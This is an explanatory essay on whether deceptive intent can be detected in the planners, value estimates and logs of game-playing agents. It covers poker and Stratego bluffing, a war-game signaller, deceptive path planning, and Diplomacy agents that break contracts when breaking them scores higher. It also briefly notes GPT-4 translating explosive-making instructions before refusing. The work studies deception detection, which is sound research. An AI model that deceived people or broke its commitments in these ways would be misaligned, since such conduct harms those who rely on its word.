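# Reading deceptive intent from the planners and value estimates of game-playing agents

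## What is inside a game-playing agent that plans without words?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that takes in the state of a game and returns a move. Such programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go, poker and Stratego. Poker and Stratego reward players who mislead each other, and strong programs for these games bluff by betting heavily on poor cards or advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. Most of them do this without writing out any reasoning. An agent is non-linguistic in this sense if the part that chooses its moves works on game states and numbers and writes no reasoning in words.

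An observer can ask a human player what a bet was for, but with a non-linguistic agent has only numbers to examine, such as move probabilities, predicted replies and estimates of who is winning. Deceptive intent means, roughly, that the agent chose a move because it would lead another player to act on a false belief. Whether an observer can find deceptive intent in the numbers depends first on which numbers the agent computes.

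### Policies, values and a search worked by hand

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. A chess program may assign all the probability to one move, while a poker program may call 70 per cent of the time and raise the other 30. A value estimate is a number that predicts how well a player will finish. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, Plaat (2026) writes V(s) for the value of a state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. In the classic chess programs, V is a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and king safety, so anyone with the source code can trace a score back to its terms. In most recent agents, a neural network computes V using millions of learned, unlabelled parameters.

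A planner is a procedure that compares actions by working out what is likely to follow from each. It needs an opponent prediction, which is the policy that the planner assigns to the other player. The oldest and most pessimistic prediction is that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the planner's side. Planning on that assumption is called minimax, and Plaat gives an example small enough to do by hand. The agent has three moves, here labelled A, B and C. The opponent has three replies to each, and a value estimate scores the nine resulting positions, with high numbers good for the agent.

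| Move | Scores after the three replies | Predicted reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | the one scoring 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | the one scoring 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | the one scoring 1 | 1 |

The agent plays B, and the value of the whole position is 2. The search leaves a record of nine scores, three predicted replies, three values for comparison and one choice. Move A could have led to a 6, but the table shows that the planner rejected it because it predicted a reply worth 1. If the opponent instead picked replies at random, the averages would be 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, and the agent would play C. So the choice of B depends as much on the prediction about the opponent as on the positions.

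Real programs store less than this table shows. Most use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it cannot beat the best one found so far. If the search goes through the table from the top, its best value so far is 2 when it reaches C. The first reply to C scores 1, so C can be worth at most 1, and the search skips the 6 and the 5. It stores only this upper limit for C. Chess programs typically save the depth of the search, the value, the best move and a note on whether the value is exact or only a limit. The files still grow large. Plaat gives a size of 1.8 gigabytes for the full table from a three-minute search at 100,000 positions per second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second.

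Where a network supplies the policy and the values, it usually learned them through self-play. The agent plays against itself, and training shifts probability towards actions that led to wins. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained this way for an online war game on a grid, where each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them. One network played both sides, and its only feedback was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it took first place in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. Straka and colleagues describe feints as a natural part of this game, since an advance on one flank can mask the real attack on another. Training did not reward feints directly, so if the agent has learned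 to feint, it did so because feinting wins, and there is no hand-written code for feinting that an observer could inspect.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play is usually meant to find an equilibrium, a set of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium policy is safe against the strongest possible opponent, but it may not be the best policy against a particular opponent because it isn't tailored to that opponent's mistakes.

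### Hidden cards and simultaneous orders

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, so every player can see the whole position, though they may overlook a threat in it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, say that the right approach in such games is conceptually simple: pick the move that leads to the most valuable position. In poker, players can't see each other's cards and have to infer them from the betting. When others draw inferences from a player's behaviour, the player can act to influence what they infer. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, thought real life was like this, a matter of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

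Simultaneous moves have the same effect without any cards, because each player chooses without knowing the others' choices. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. They treat it as a game in turns in which the second player can't see the first player's move. The equilibrium policy is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against this policy, rock loses one point to paper and wins two from scissors, so on average it earns −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0. Paper and scissors also average zero.

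A planner that only compared the three values would find them equal, so it could not derive the 40, 40 and 20 percent split from them. The percentages still matter, because a player who always chose rock would soon face paper every time and lose a point a round. When information is hidden, the value of an action can therefore depend on how often the player takes it, which makes a single logged value less informative than it would be in chess.

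Poker players bet on who holds the best cards, and the stakes go into a common pot. A player who faces no bet may check, which costs nothing, or bet. A player who faces a bet may fold and give up what they have staked, call by matching the bet, or raise it. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot and need not show any cards. Otherwise the remaining players reveal their hands and the best one wins. A bluff is a strong bet on a weak hand, meant to make better hands fold. Slow play is the reverse, a weak bet on a strong hand. Opponents usually don't see the cards behind a successful bluff, but a record of the agent's side contains them.

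Brown and colleagues use a simplified card game to show how much a complete policy contains. Each of two players gets one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. A full policy for one turn consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card the player might hold. Anyone who knew these probabilities could use Bayes' rule to work out what a raise reveals about the player's card. For example, if the policy never raises on a two, a raise rules out a two. The meaning of a bet therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

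In Diplomacy, players can see almost everything on the board. Seven players, each running a European power from 1901 onwards, move armies and fleets over a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of these regions are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright, though most games end earlier by agreement or at a fixed date. Each unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and fleets can carry armies across water. The side with more support normally wins a contested region, while equal support usually produces a standoff, so players rarely make much progress without help. Before the main moves, players talk privately in pairs. They then all submit their orders at once, and their promises are not binding. The orders and conversations are secret, so a player's own next move is the obvious thing to lie about.

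Self-play also becomes a less reliable way to train an agent here. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an algorithm with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game did poorly among several humans, because its policy did not fit the norms and expectations of possible allies. An agent for the full game needs to predict what people will do, and equilibrium play alone does not provide those predictions.

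### Three designs

The oldest arrangement is a planner written in code. Deep Blue had one, and so does Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, although its code compares numbers produced by neural networks. Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces, whose types stay hidden from the opponent until they fight, and tries to capture the other's flag. Before a move, Ataraxos draws possible identities for the opponent's pieces from a network trained to guess them. It plays out candidate moves under each guess, estimates the values of the resulting positions and uses them to adjust its policy. In a 20-game series, it beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. An observer with access to the program could store every guess, every value and the policy before and after the adjustment.

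A planner can also steer a language model. In Meta's Diplomacy agent CICERO, a planner chooses moves and a dialogue model writes messages to fit them. Only the planner counts as non-linguistic. This design produces an unusual record, in which an observer can compare a planned move with the message CICERO sent about it.

The remaining design is a network that acts without any external search. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained one such network, DeepNash, on the same game as Ataraxos. DeepNash takes in its own pieces, the public facts about both sides and the last 40 moves. It outputs one value estimate and a probability for each action, and a filter then removes very unlikely actions and obvious mistakes. The system has no explicit model of the opponent and does not separately calculate what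 the hidden pieces are likely to be. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on an online platform.

The log of a DeepNash move contains less than the Ataraxos record, with no predicted replies and no comparison of imagined futures. The Generals.io agent's output is similar. On the largest board, which has 23 by 23 cells and nine options per cell, it returns 4,761 probabilities and a value. Such a network may still do something like planning internally, but nobody can tell from the output.

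### Three ways of reading them

The simplest method is to inspect the logs. Plaat quotes an example from the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players. Move 37 of the second game astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, a former European champion, later went through the data at DeepMind, the company that built the program. He found that a human player would have been very unlikely to consider the move, and that AlphaGo's analysis had pointed to a different continuation a few moves earlier. The search favoured move 37 only after Lee had played move 36. Fan Hui took the prediction and the change of plan from the data, but he added the boldness himself when he wrote that AlphaGo "boldly decided" the move would work better.

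A counterfactual query reruns the planner or the value function with one fact changed, to see whether the choice changes. Replacing the hostile opponent with a random one in the table above was such a query, and it changed the choice from B to C. In poker, an observer could keep the betting fixed and deal the agent a different hand. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works even on a network with no visible planner. However, the observer must think of the right fact to change, and a network may respond erratically to situations unlike those in its training.

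The third approach examines the network's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from these activations, such as whether the opponent's advancing piece is a strong one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it to choose a move. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

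An observer who had all of this for a single move, with every number stored and every rerun allowed, could completely explain the choice of B in the table above. The record would still contain no deceptive intent, because nothing in the table represents what the opponent believes. Agents for poker, Stratego and Diplomacy compute much more, in some cases including estimates of how other players will respond to a bet or a message. Does a complete record of those numbers amount to a readable intention, or does the reader still have to supply the intention, as Fan Hui supplied the boldness?

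## What would show that such an agent intends to deceive?

Whether an agent's recorded numbers can show an intention to deceive depends on what such an intention is. Some researchers define deception by AI systems as a pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in others. Other researchers also require that the agent acted in order to bring about a particular effect, which makes its reasons matter.

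### Definitions with and without intent

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional account of deception. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, because she did not intend the mistake. Deception does not require words, so a move in a game can deceive too. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief.

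Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception without reference to intention, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They do not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals because, they argue, what matters for managing risk is whether it behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, takes the same approach and looks at whether the receiver of a signal forms a false belief and then acts to the system's benefit.

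Game-playing agents easily meet this definition. Every competitive agent pursues winning rather than truth, so it meets the definition if its opponents regularly end up with false beliefs. An observer could often determine that from game records and interviews with the opponents, without examining the agent's internal workings. This may be enough for a regulator, but it does little to explain why the agent made a particular move.

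Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt put intention back in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), drawing on Mahon and on another philosopher of deception, Thomas Carson. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate their definition as three conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

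- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention both have behavioural meanings here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the test for intention with a gardener, Alice, who waters her plants, which then grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow.

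### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply these definitions to a game small enough to work by hand. They write it as a structural causal game, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable is a matter of chance, a player's decision or a payoff. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when choosing. The game specifies how chance variables and payoffs depend on their causes, while the players' policies determine the decisions. A setting is one complete outcome of the chance events. Together, the setting and the policies determine the value of every variable, so an observer can change one variable and calculate what would follow.

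The war game has two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees that choice and then either attacks or holds off. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and otherwise nothing. The signaller earns 2 if the target holds off. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

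| Signaller's type and action | Payoff if the target holds off | Payoff if the target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Since strong and weak signallers both defend, a defence gives the target no information. The target still puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 0.9, so it expects 0.9 points from holding off and 0.1 from attacking. A strong signaller gets 3 by defending, the most it can get. A weak one gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack.

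The weak signaller gives up a point by defending, so it must be defending for some other benefit. If the target were certain not to attack, whatever it saw, the weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. By the definition, then, it defends in order to stop the target from attacking.

The formal test makes the same comparison between whole policies. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were certain to hold off, the honest policy would earn 3, which is at least as good as 2.9, so the signaller intends the target to hold off. That certainty changes the outcome only when the signaller is weak, because a strong signaller defends under either policy and the target holds off anyway. Ward and colleagues' full definition excludes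 settings in which the alternative would have produced the same outcome, so compared with the honest policy, only a weak signaller intends the target to hold off.

The target's false belief is also easy to establish. When a weak signaller defends, the target holds off, just as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would attack if it had observed that the signaller was weak. In the behavioural sense, the target therefore believes that the signaller is strong.

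The signaller does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and its behaviour therefore reveals no belief about its own strength. Carson's version of the traditional definition allows for deceivers who have no belief either way. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. However, when Starace and colleagues adapt the definition to algorithms, they require that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. The weak signaller, the definition's simplest example, would also defend if it were strong, so this small change means it does not count as a deceiver.

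The three conditions require the signaller to intend the target's decision, but not to intend the target's false belief or compute anything about it. A planner that stored only two predictions, "defend, no attack" and "retreat, attack", could meet all three. The traditional definition is stricter because it requires the deceiver to intend to cause the false belief.

### The deception check and its limits

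Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. Its inputs are the game, both players' policies, a reference policy for comparison and one proposition, such as "the signaller is strong". For each setting, the program checks whether the signaller intends the target's decision, whether each player believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. It reports deception if any setting meets all the conditions. The war game has only two settings. The program finds deception in the one where the signaller is weak, but not in the one where the signaller is strong and the proposition is true.

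They then used the check as a shield during training. The signaller starts with a policy known to be safe and adopts one with a higher reward only if it passes the check. The signaller learned the deceptive policy without the shield and the best honest policy with it. A signaller trained with a simpler remedy also learned the best honest policy. This remedy removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's, so the signaller learns as if it could not influence the target.

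A second game shows a drawback of the simpler remedy. The signaller knows a number from 0 to 2, and the target bets on what it is. The signaller normally profits when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would profit more from a particular wrong bet. The signaller can earn points only by influencing the target, so under the simpler remedy it had nothing to learn. The shielded signaller learned to report the number honestly.

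The check is exact for these games, but it requires a complete causal model, including the payoffs and the target's policy, which Sahbane and colleagues hold fixed. Each player also makes only one decision. The program goes through every setting, two in the war game and six in the number game. The simplified card game in the previous section has 52 × 51 = 2,652 deals, and real poker has far more. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling the settings in larger games, although a sample could miss a rare deception.

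The result also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the observer compares always defending with always retreating. If the target were certain to hold off, always retreating would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than 2.9. The check would then find no intent, although the signaller's behaviour is the same. The observer therefore needs to include the honest alternative in the comparison, but that alternative may not be obvious in a game as complicated as Diplomacy.

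### Does intent have to be inside the agent?

These tests concern what an agent does and what it would do if circumstances changed, not its activations or search logs. Two agents that would make the same choices in every version of the war game have the same intentions by the behavioural definition, even if one runs a search and the other looks up its moves in a table. On this view, an agent's internals can be evidence of intent but do not constitute it. That evidence is valuable because an observer can rarely test every version of a game, and a log of predicted replies and values can show what a planner would have chosen if a reply had been different.

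Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to non-linguistic agents in the video game CoinRun, without needing to look inside their networks. One agent was trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Making the coin easy to get did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not its reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

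The result of the CoinRun test also depends on what counts as the agent. A trained network might go on defending in a war game where the target never attacks, and would then fail the test for intent. If its developers retrained it in that game, it would learn to retreat when weak. Training produced the habit of defending because it kept the target from attacking, but the finished network may be unable to adjust when that reason disappears. For an agent trained through self-play, a claim of intent therefore has to specify whether it is about the network or the whole training process.

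Ward and colleagues also give a subjective definition, in which the causal model is the agent's own picture of the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his picture of the world the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. They prove that the subjective and behavioural definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher payoff. Real agents don't fully meet these conditions, so inferring their intent from their behaviour can give the wrong answer.

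Their own example of the problem comes from the language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, because it stopped helping once the user was guaranteed to have it. The added sentence was supposed to change only what the user knew, but naming C-4 may also have changed what the model took the text to be about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

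People who think intent requires a particular internal structure can use this case to support their view. Representationalists hold that a belief needs an internal state that stands for what the agent believes. Park and colleagues cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions, which are that such states can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly says that whether a behaviour is strategic deception or a reflex depends on the deceiver's beliefs. A simple reflex to defend would fail the behavioural test because it would not change when it became certain that no attack would come. A huge lookup table with a suitable response for every altered game would pass, but representationalists would say it has no intentions because nothing in it stands for the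 target or the target's beliefs.

The usual reply is that the same mental state can exist in very different bodies. Park and colleagues point out that mammals and octopuses both feel pain although their brains have very different structures. An observer who looked for only one kind of internal state might miss a working intention in an unfamiliar form. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief and desire by how much structure they require. Dispositionalism, which requires little, treats a belief as a set of tendencies to act in actual and possible circumstances. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests avoiding part of the dispute by speaking of an AI system's models, goals and probabilities without first deciding whether it has a mind.

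For a game-playing agent, the disagreement is over whether predicting the opponent's replies is enough to show intent. A planner that holds off an attack by predicting the opponent's reply can satisfy the behavioural definition, while a representationalist would also look for a representation of the opponent's belief. This extra requirement is useful in practice because two agents can behave alike in every test but differ in an untested situation, and knowing how each one chooses may be the only way to anticipate the difference.

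### Four hard cases

A player can withhold information. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception, for instance when someone hides part of a newspaper so that another person does not learn of an earthquake. Mahon objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the other person is then ignorant, not mistaken. The AI definitions above likewise require a false belief, but the war game shows how hard it can be to tell ignorance from false belief. The target correctly puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 0.9, both before and after the signaller acts. The weak signaller has only avoided revealing its weakness. Under the behavioural definition, the target still has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it were certain that the signaller was strong. Carson's account gives this definition some support, since he also counts keeping a false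 belief going as deception, and a retreat would have corrected the target's belief.

Representing beliefs as probabilities would separate some of these cases. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the listener updates its probabilities using its own model of how the speaker behaves. If a weak signaller defends, a target that had put the probability of a strong signaller at 0.9 would stay at 0.9 if it knew that both types defend. If it had expected weak signallers to retreat, it would move to 1, so the defence would have made it more confident of something false.

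A truthful act can also mislead. In a joke Mahon retells, Pavel truthfully says he is going to Pinsk, expecting the distrustful Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, Pavel has deceived him. Similarly, a poker player might bet heavily on a strong hand against an opponent who will take the bet for a bluff. The behavioural definition covers these cases because it does not require a false statement, but the observer has to test the right proposition, which in the poker example is "the hand is weak". Checking statements against facts would miss such deception. Starace and colleagues report that a deceptive game character, tested on language-model players, used misdirection rather than invented claims in 95.8 per cent of its successful deceptions.

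Suppose next that a Diplomacy player promises support, plans to give it and later finds a better move. The player broke a commitment, but the promise was not deceptive under the intent-based definition because the player believed it when making it. Park and colleagues treat keeping a promise as part of honest commitment, and an agent that regularly broke sincere promises could count as deceptive under their definition because its partners would regularly be wrong. The intent-based definition is also complicated to apply here, because intention attaches to a policy. If the agent's policy is to make promises to win trust and break them whenever that helps it, each plan may be sincere at the time while the policy as a whole exploits false beliefs. The war game cannot represent this because each player makes only one decision.

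Finally, an agent may foresee that it will cause a false belief without intending to. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers sometimes treat such near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, but under this definition they are not intended.

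Changing one payoff in the war game produces the same kind of case. Suppose a weak signaller, like a strong one, earns its extra point by defending instead of retreating. It still defends, the target wrongly treats it as strong, and the signaller benefits when the target holds off. But if the target were certain to hold off either way, the weak signaller would get 3 by defending and 2 by retreating, so it would defend anyway. The target's false belief benefits the signaller but is no longer its reason for defending. A planner's log could contain the same move and the same predicted reply in both versions of the game. An observer would have to examine the payoffs or rerun the choice with the reply held fixed to tell the versions apart.

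### What an observer would need to find

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the philosophical distinctions to researchers who examine networks, since a system can cause a false belief by accident. The other player's internals can help to establish the mistake. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes how a victim's false beliefs lead it to overestimate the value of its actions, and measures the loss by comparison with a player able to see through the deception. But a victim's mistake cannot show why the deceiver acted. For that, an observer would need to find the following in the agent that made the move:

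- The agent's computation contained the relevant fact, such as its own cards or its next move, when it acted.
- The agent had an honest alternative, and its predictions or values allow a comparison between the two.
- It predicted a reply from the other player, and the prediction depended on what that player would see or hear.
- The predicted reply depended on the other player being mistaken, so it would change if that player knew the fact.
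- The agent chose the move because of that reply. If the observer holds the reply fixed and reruns the choice, the agent switches to the honest alternative.
- If the agent made a promise, its plan at that moment already conflicted with it. The move it finally played is not enough.
- To satisfy a representationalist, the agent also contained an estimate of what the other player believed, and altering that estimate changes the choice.

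## Can deception be read from the replies a planner expects?

If an agent chose a move because it expected the other player to make a mistake, the replies its planner predicted should contain the evidence. Whether they do depends on how the planner models the opponent. Some planners model an opponent who never errs, while others model what would mislead the opponent.

### Traps in chess

In the minimax example from the first section, the planner rejected move A because it expected the opponent to choose the reply worth 1, not the one worth 6. A human might play A as a trap, hoping the opponent would overlook the right reply, but minimax ignores that possibility.

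*Giraffe* (2015), which describes a neural-network chess program, discusses a move that leads to a better position unless the opponent finds an extremely complicated reply. Playing it might make sense against a much weaker opponent, but almost all chess programs avoid the gamble and assume the opponent will play perfectly, as far as their own search can calculate. As Plaat puts it, minimax assumes that the opponent uses the same knowledge as the program.

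Such a program can still set traps, because its best move may also make it easy for the opponent to go wrong. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that even grandmaster games contain many positions in which one wrong move gives the other side a fairly simple win. An observer can look for such traps by comparing a shallow search with a deep one, since a move that scores well in the first and badly in the second is probably a mistake that weaker players would make. The comparison reveals a trap, but it can't show that the program chose its move to set one, because the program's calculation never assumed that the opponent would make the mistake.

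Some programs do predict mistakes. *CogniPlay* (2025) describes an early modification of minimax that used knowledge of the opponent's search method, and a later version that inferred which mixture of ready-made opponent models best predicted the opponent's moves. A current example is a family of bots, based on Leela Chess Zero, that start a piece down against humans. Mcgowan explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that developers train them on games between a network that is a piece down and a network that plays like a human. In one version, the search also kept the opponent's policy fixed at a weak, human-like level to look for moves that people are likely to miss.

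Suppose the planner in the first section expects the opponent to answer B and C correctly, but to miss the right reply to A four times out of five and play the one worth 6. Move A is now worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, while B is still worth 2, so the planner plays A. If an observer reruns the choice with a perfect opponent, the planner goes back to B, which shows that it chose A because it expected the mistake.

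The log still doesn't show what the opponent believes. Its 80 per cent chance of a bad reply could describe an opponent who thinks the reply is safe or one who moves without thinking about safety. Leela Chess Zero also has a cruder setting, called contempt, that predicts no particular mistake. The user enters the difference between the two players' ratings, and the program adjusts its estimates of how the game will end. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the search will still find tactical combinations beyond the entered playing strength. A log made with this setting would show that the program was playing for a win against a lower-rated opponent, which is weaker evidence of a trap than a predicted bad reply.

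### Planning around an observer's guess

In deceptive path planning, the planner does represent what someone else believes. The task is to reach a destination while keeping an observer from working out where the traveller is going. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible places, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one.

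Their planner contains a model of the observer, which assigns a probability to each possible destination at every point on the map. The probabilities rest on the assumption that travellers take efficient routes. For each destination, the model takes the length of the shortest route from the current position and subtracts the length of the shortest route from the start. The lower the result, the more probable the destination. Suppose the real destination and a decoy are both 10 kilometres from the start, and the convoy is now 7 kilometres from the real destination and 5 from the decoy. The results are −3 and −5, so the observer considers the decoy more likely.

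Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real destination is more probable than every other, and deceptive otherwise. A deceptive step may make a decoy look more likely, or only leave the observer unable to choose between the destinations. Near the real destination, every step is truthful. With one decoy, the minimum size of this zone is (b + r − d) / 2, where b is the distance between the two destinations, r is the distance from the start to the real one, and d is the distance from the start to the decoy. If the destinations in the example are 8 kilometres apart, this gives (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4 kilometres. The convoy can't hide its destination any closer than that, so the planner looks for a route that stays deceptive until the convoy is about 4 kilometres away.

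The experiments tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from video games. The table gives the results for ordinary shortest paths and two of the deceptive strategies. The percentages are the share of routes that were deceptive at each point on the way to the truthful zone.

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% of the way | 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
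| To the decoy first, then to the real destination | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest route found without truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the shortest paths were deceptive early on, although the program that produced them had no model of an observer. Several destinations often lie in roughly the same direction, so even an honest traveller's early steps may not reveal where it is going. A misleading step is therefore poor evidence of intent. The search behind the last row is much better evidence, because it discards points where the observer would guess correctly and accepts a route about 15 per cent longer than the shortest one. An observer who removed that filter and reran the search would find no other reason for the extra distance. The intent is easy to read here because Masters and Sardina wrote it into the program.

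The planner's prediction may still be wrong about real people. When a convoy reaches the decoy and keeps driving, a human watcher knows at once that the decoy was not the destination, but the planner's model predicts that the observer will stay deceived until much later. Masters and Sardina also assume that the observer does not expect deception. The log can therefore show that the planner tried to create a false belief even when no real observer would have formed one.

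Later work has varied both the problems and the observers. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, extend the approach beyond route planning. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2023) adds a prediction of when a misinformed opponent will detect a change in the agent's behaviour, which helps the planner decide when to make the change. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, object that existing methods assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings and do not scale to realistic problems, so they train a network instead. A trained network need not calculate the observer's guess at each move, and if it doesn't, its log will lack the most informative number.

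The planners in *ℵ-IPOMDP* predict both the other player's beliefs and its replies, whereas the chess bots predict only replies and the path planner predicts only beliefs. For each possible action, the agent simulates how the other player's beliefs would change, works out what that player would do as a result, and values the action accordingly. One test game has two possible payoff tables. Only one player knows which is in force, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. For each move the informed player considered, a complete log would record the belief it expected the other player to form, the reply it expected to follow, and how much that reply was worth.

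The simulated beliefs may include beliefs about the deceiver. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a red player who can see the enemy general and is trying to hide their team. A certain move will give red away if the blue player knows that red has seen the general, but it may be safe if blue does not know. An observer would need to find red's estimate of what blue knows to tell whether red was taking a risk or exploiting blue's ignorance.

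### Two agents that break the same deal

Diplomacy adds the problem of promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built agents that make deals with each other and sometimes break them. The agents use formal contracts instead of conversation. Under one set of rules, two players can agree to leave each other's units and supply centres alone for the coming turn. Under the other, they agree on the exact orders each will give.

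All the agents use the same two networks, which were trained on human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. One gives a policy for each player, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning. To choose its orders, an agent draws candidates from its policy, simulates what the other players might do, and picks the candidate with the highest average value. A contract changes these simulations by ruling out some orders. Suppose the policy gives a partner a 50 per cent chance of attacking and 30 and 20 per cent chances of choosing two peaceful orders. If the agent expects the partner to keep a peace contract, these chances become 0, 60 and 40 per cent.

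The agents also use simulation to decide which deals to make. For a peace contract, an agent estimates its chance of winning with and without the deal, and proposes it if it would help. For exact orders, the agent looks for a deal that benefits both players and scores each option by multiplying the two players' gains. In both cases, it assumes both sides will keep the contract when calculating its value.

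Baseline Negotiators always keep their contracts. They won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, but their reliability made them exploitable. Kramár and colleagues tested them against two kinds of agent that negotiate exactly as they do and differ from them only when choosing orders.

| | Simple Deviator | Conditional Deviator |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal when making it | Assumes both sides keep it | Assumes both sides keep it |
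| Prediction of the partner's orders | Ignores the deal | Assumes the partner keeps it |
| Choice of its own orders | Picks the best candidate, ignoring the deal | Compares the best candidate overall with the best one that keeps the deal |
| When it breaks the deal | Its choice happens to conflict with the deal | Breaking the deal has a higher estimated value |

Even the Simple Deviator significantly outperformed the Baseline Negotiators. The Conditional Deviator outperformed them overwhelmingly, winning two or three times as often according to Kramár and colleagues. Each comparison used 10,000 games. Inferring intent from results is risky, because the Simple Deviator profits from breaking promises without ever calculating that profit.

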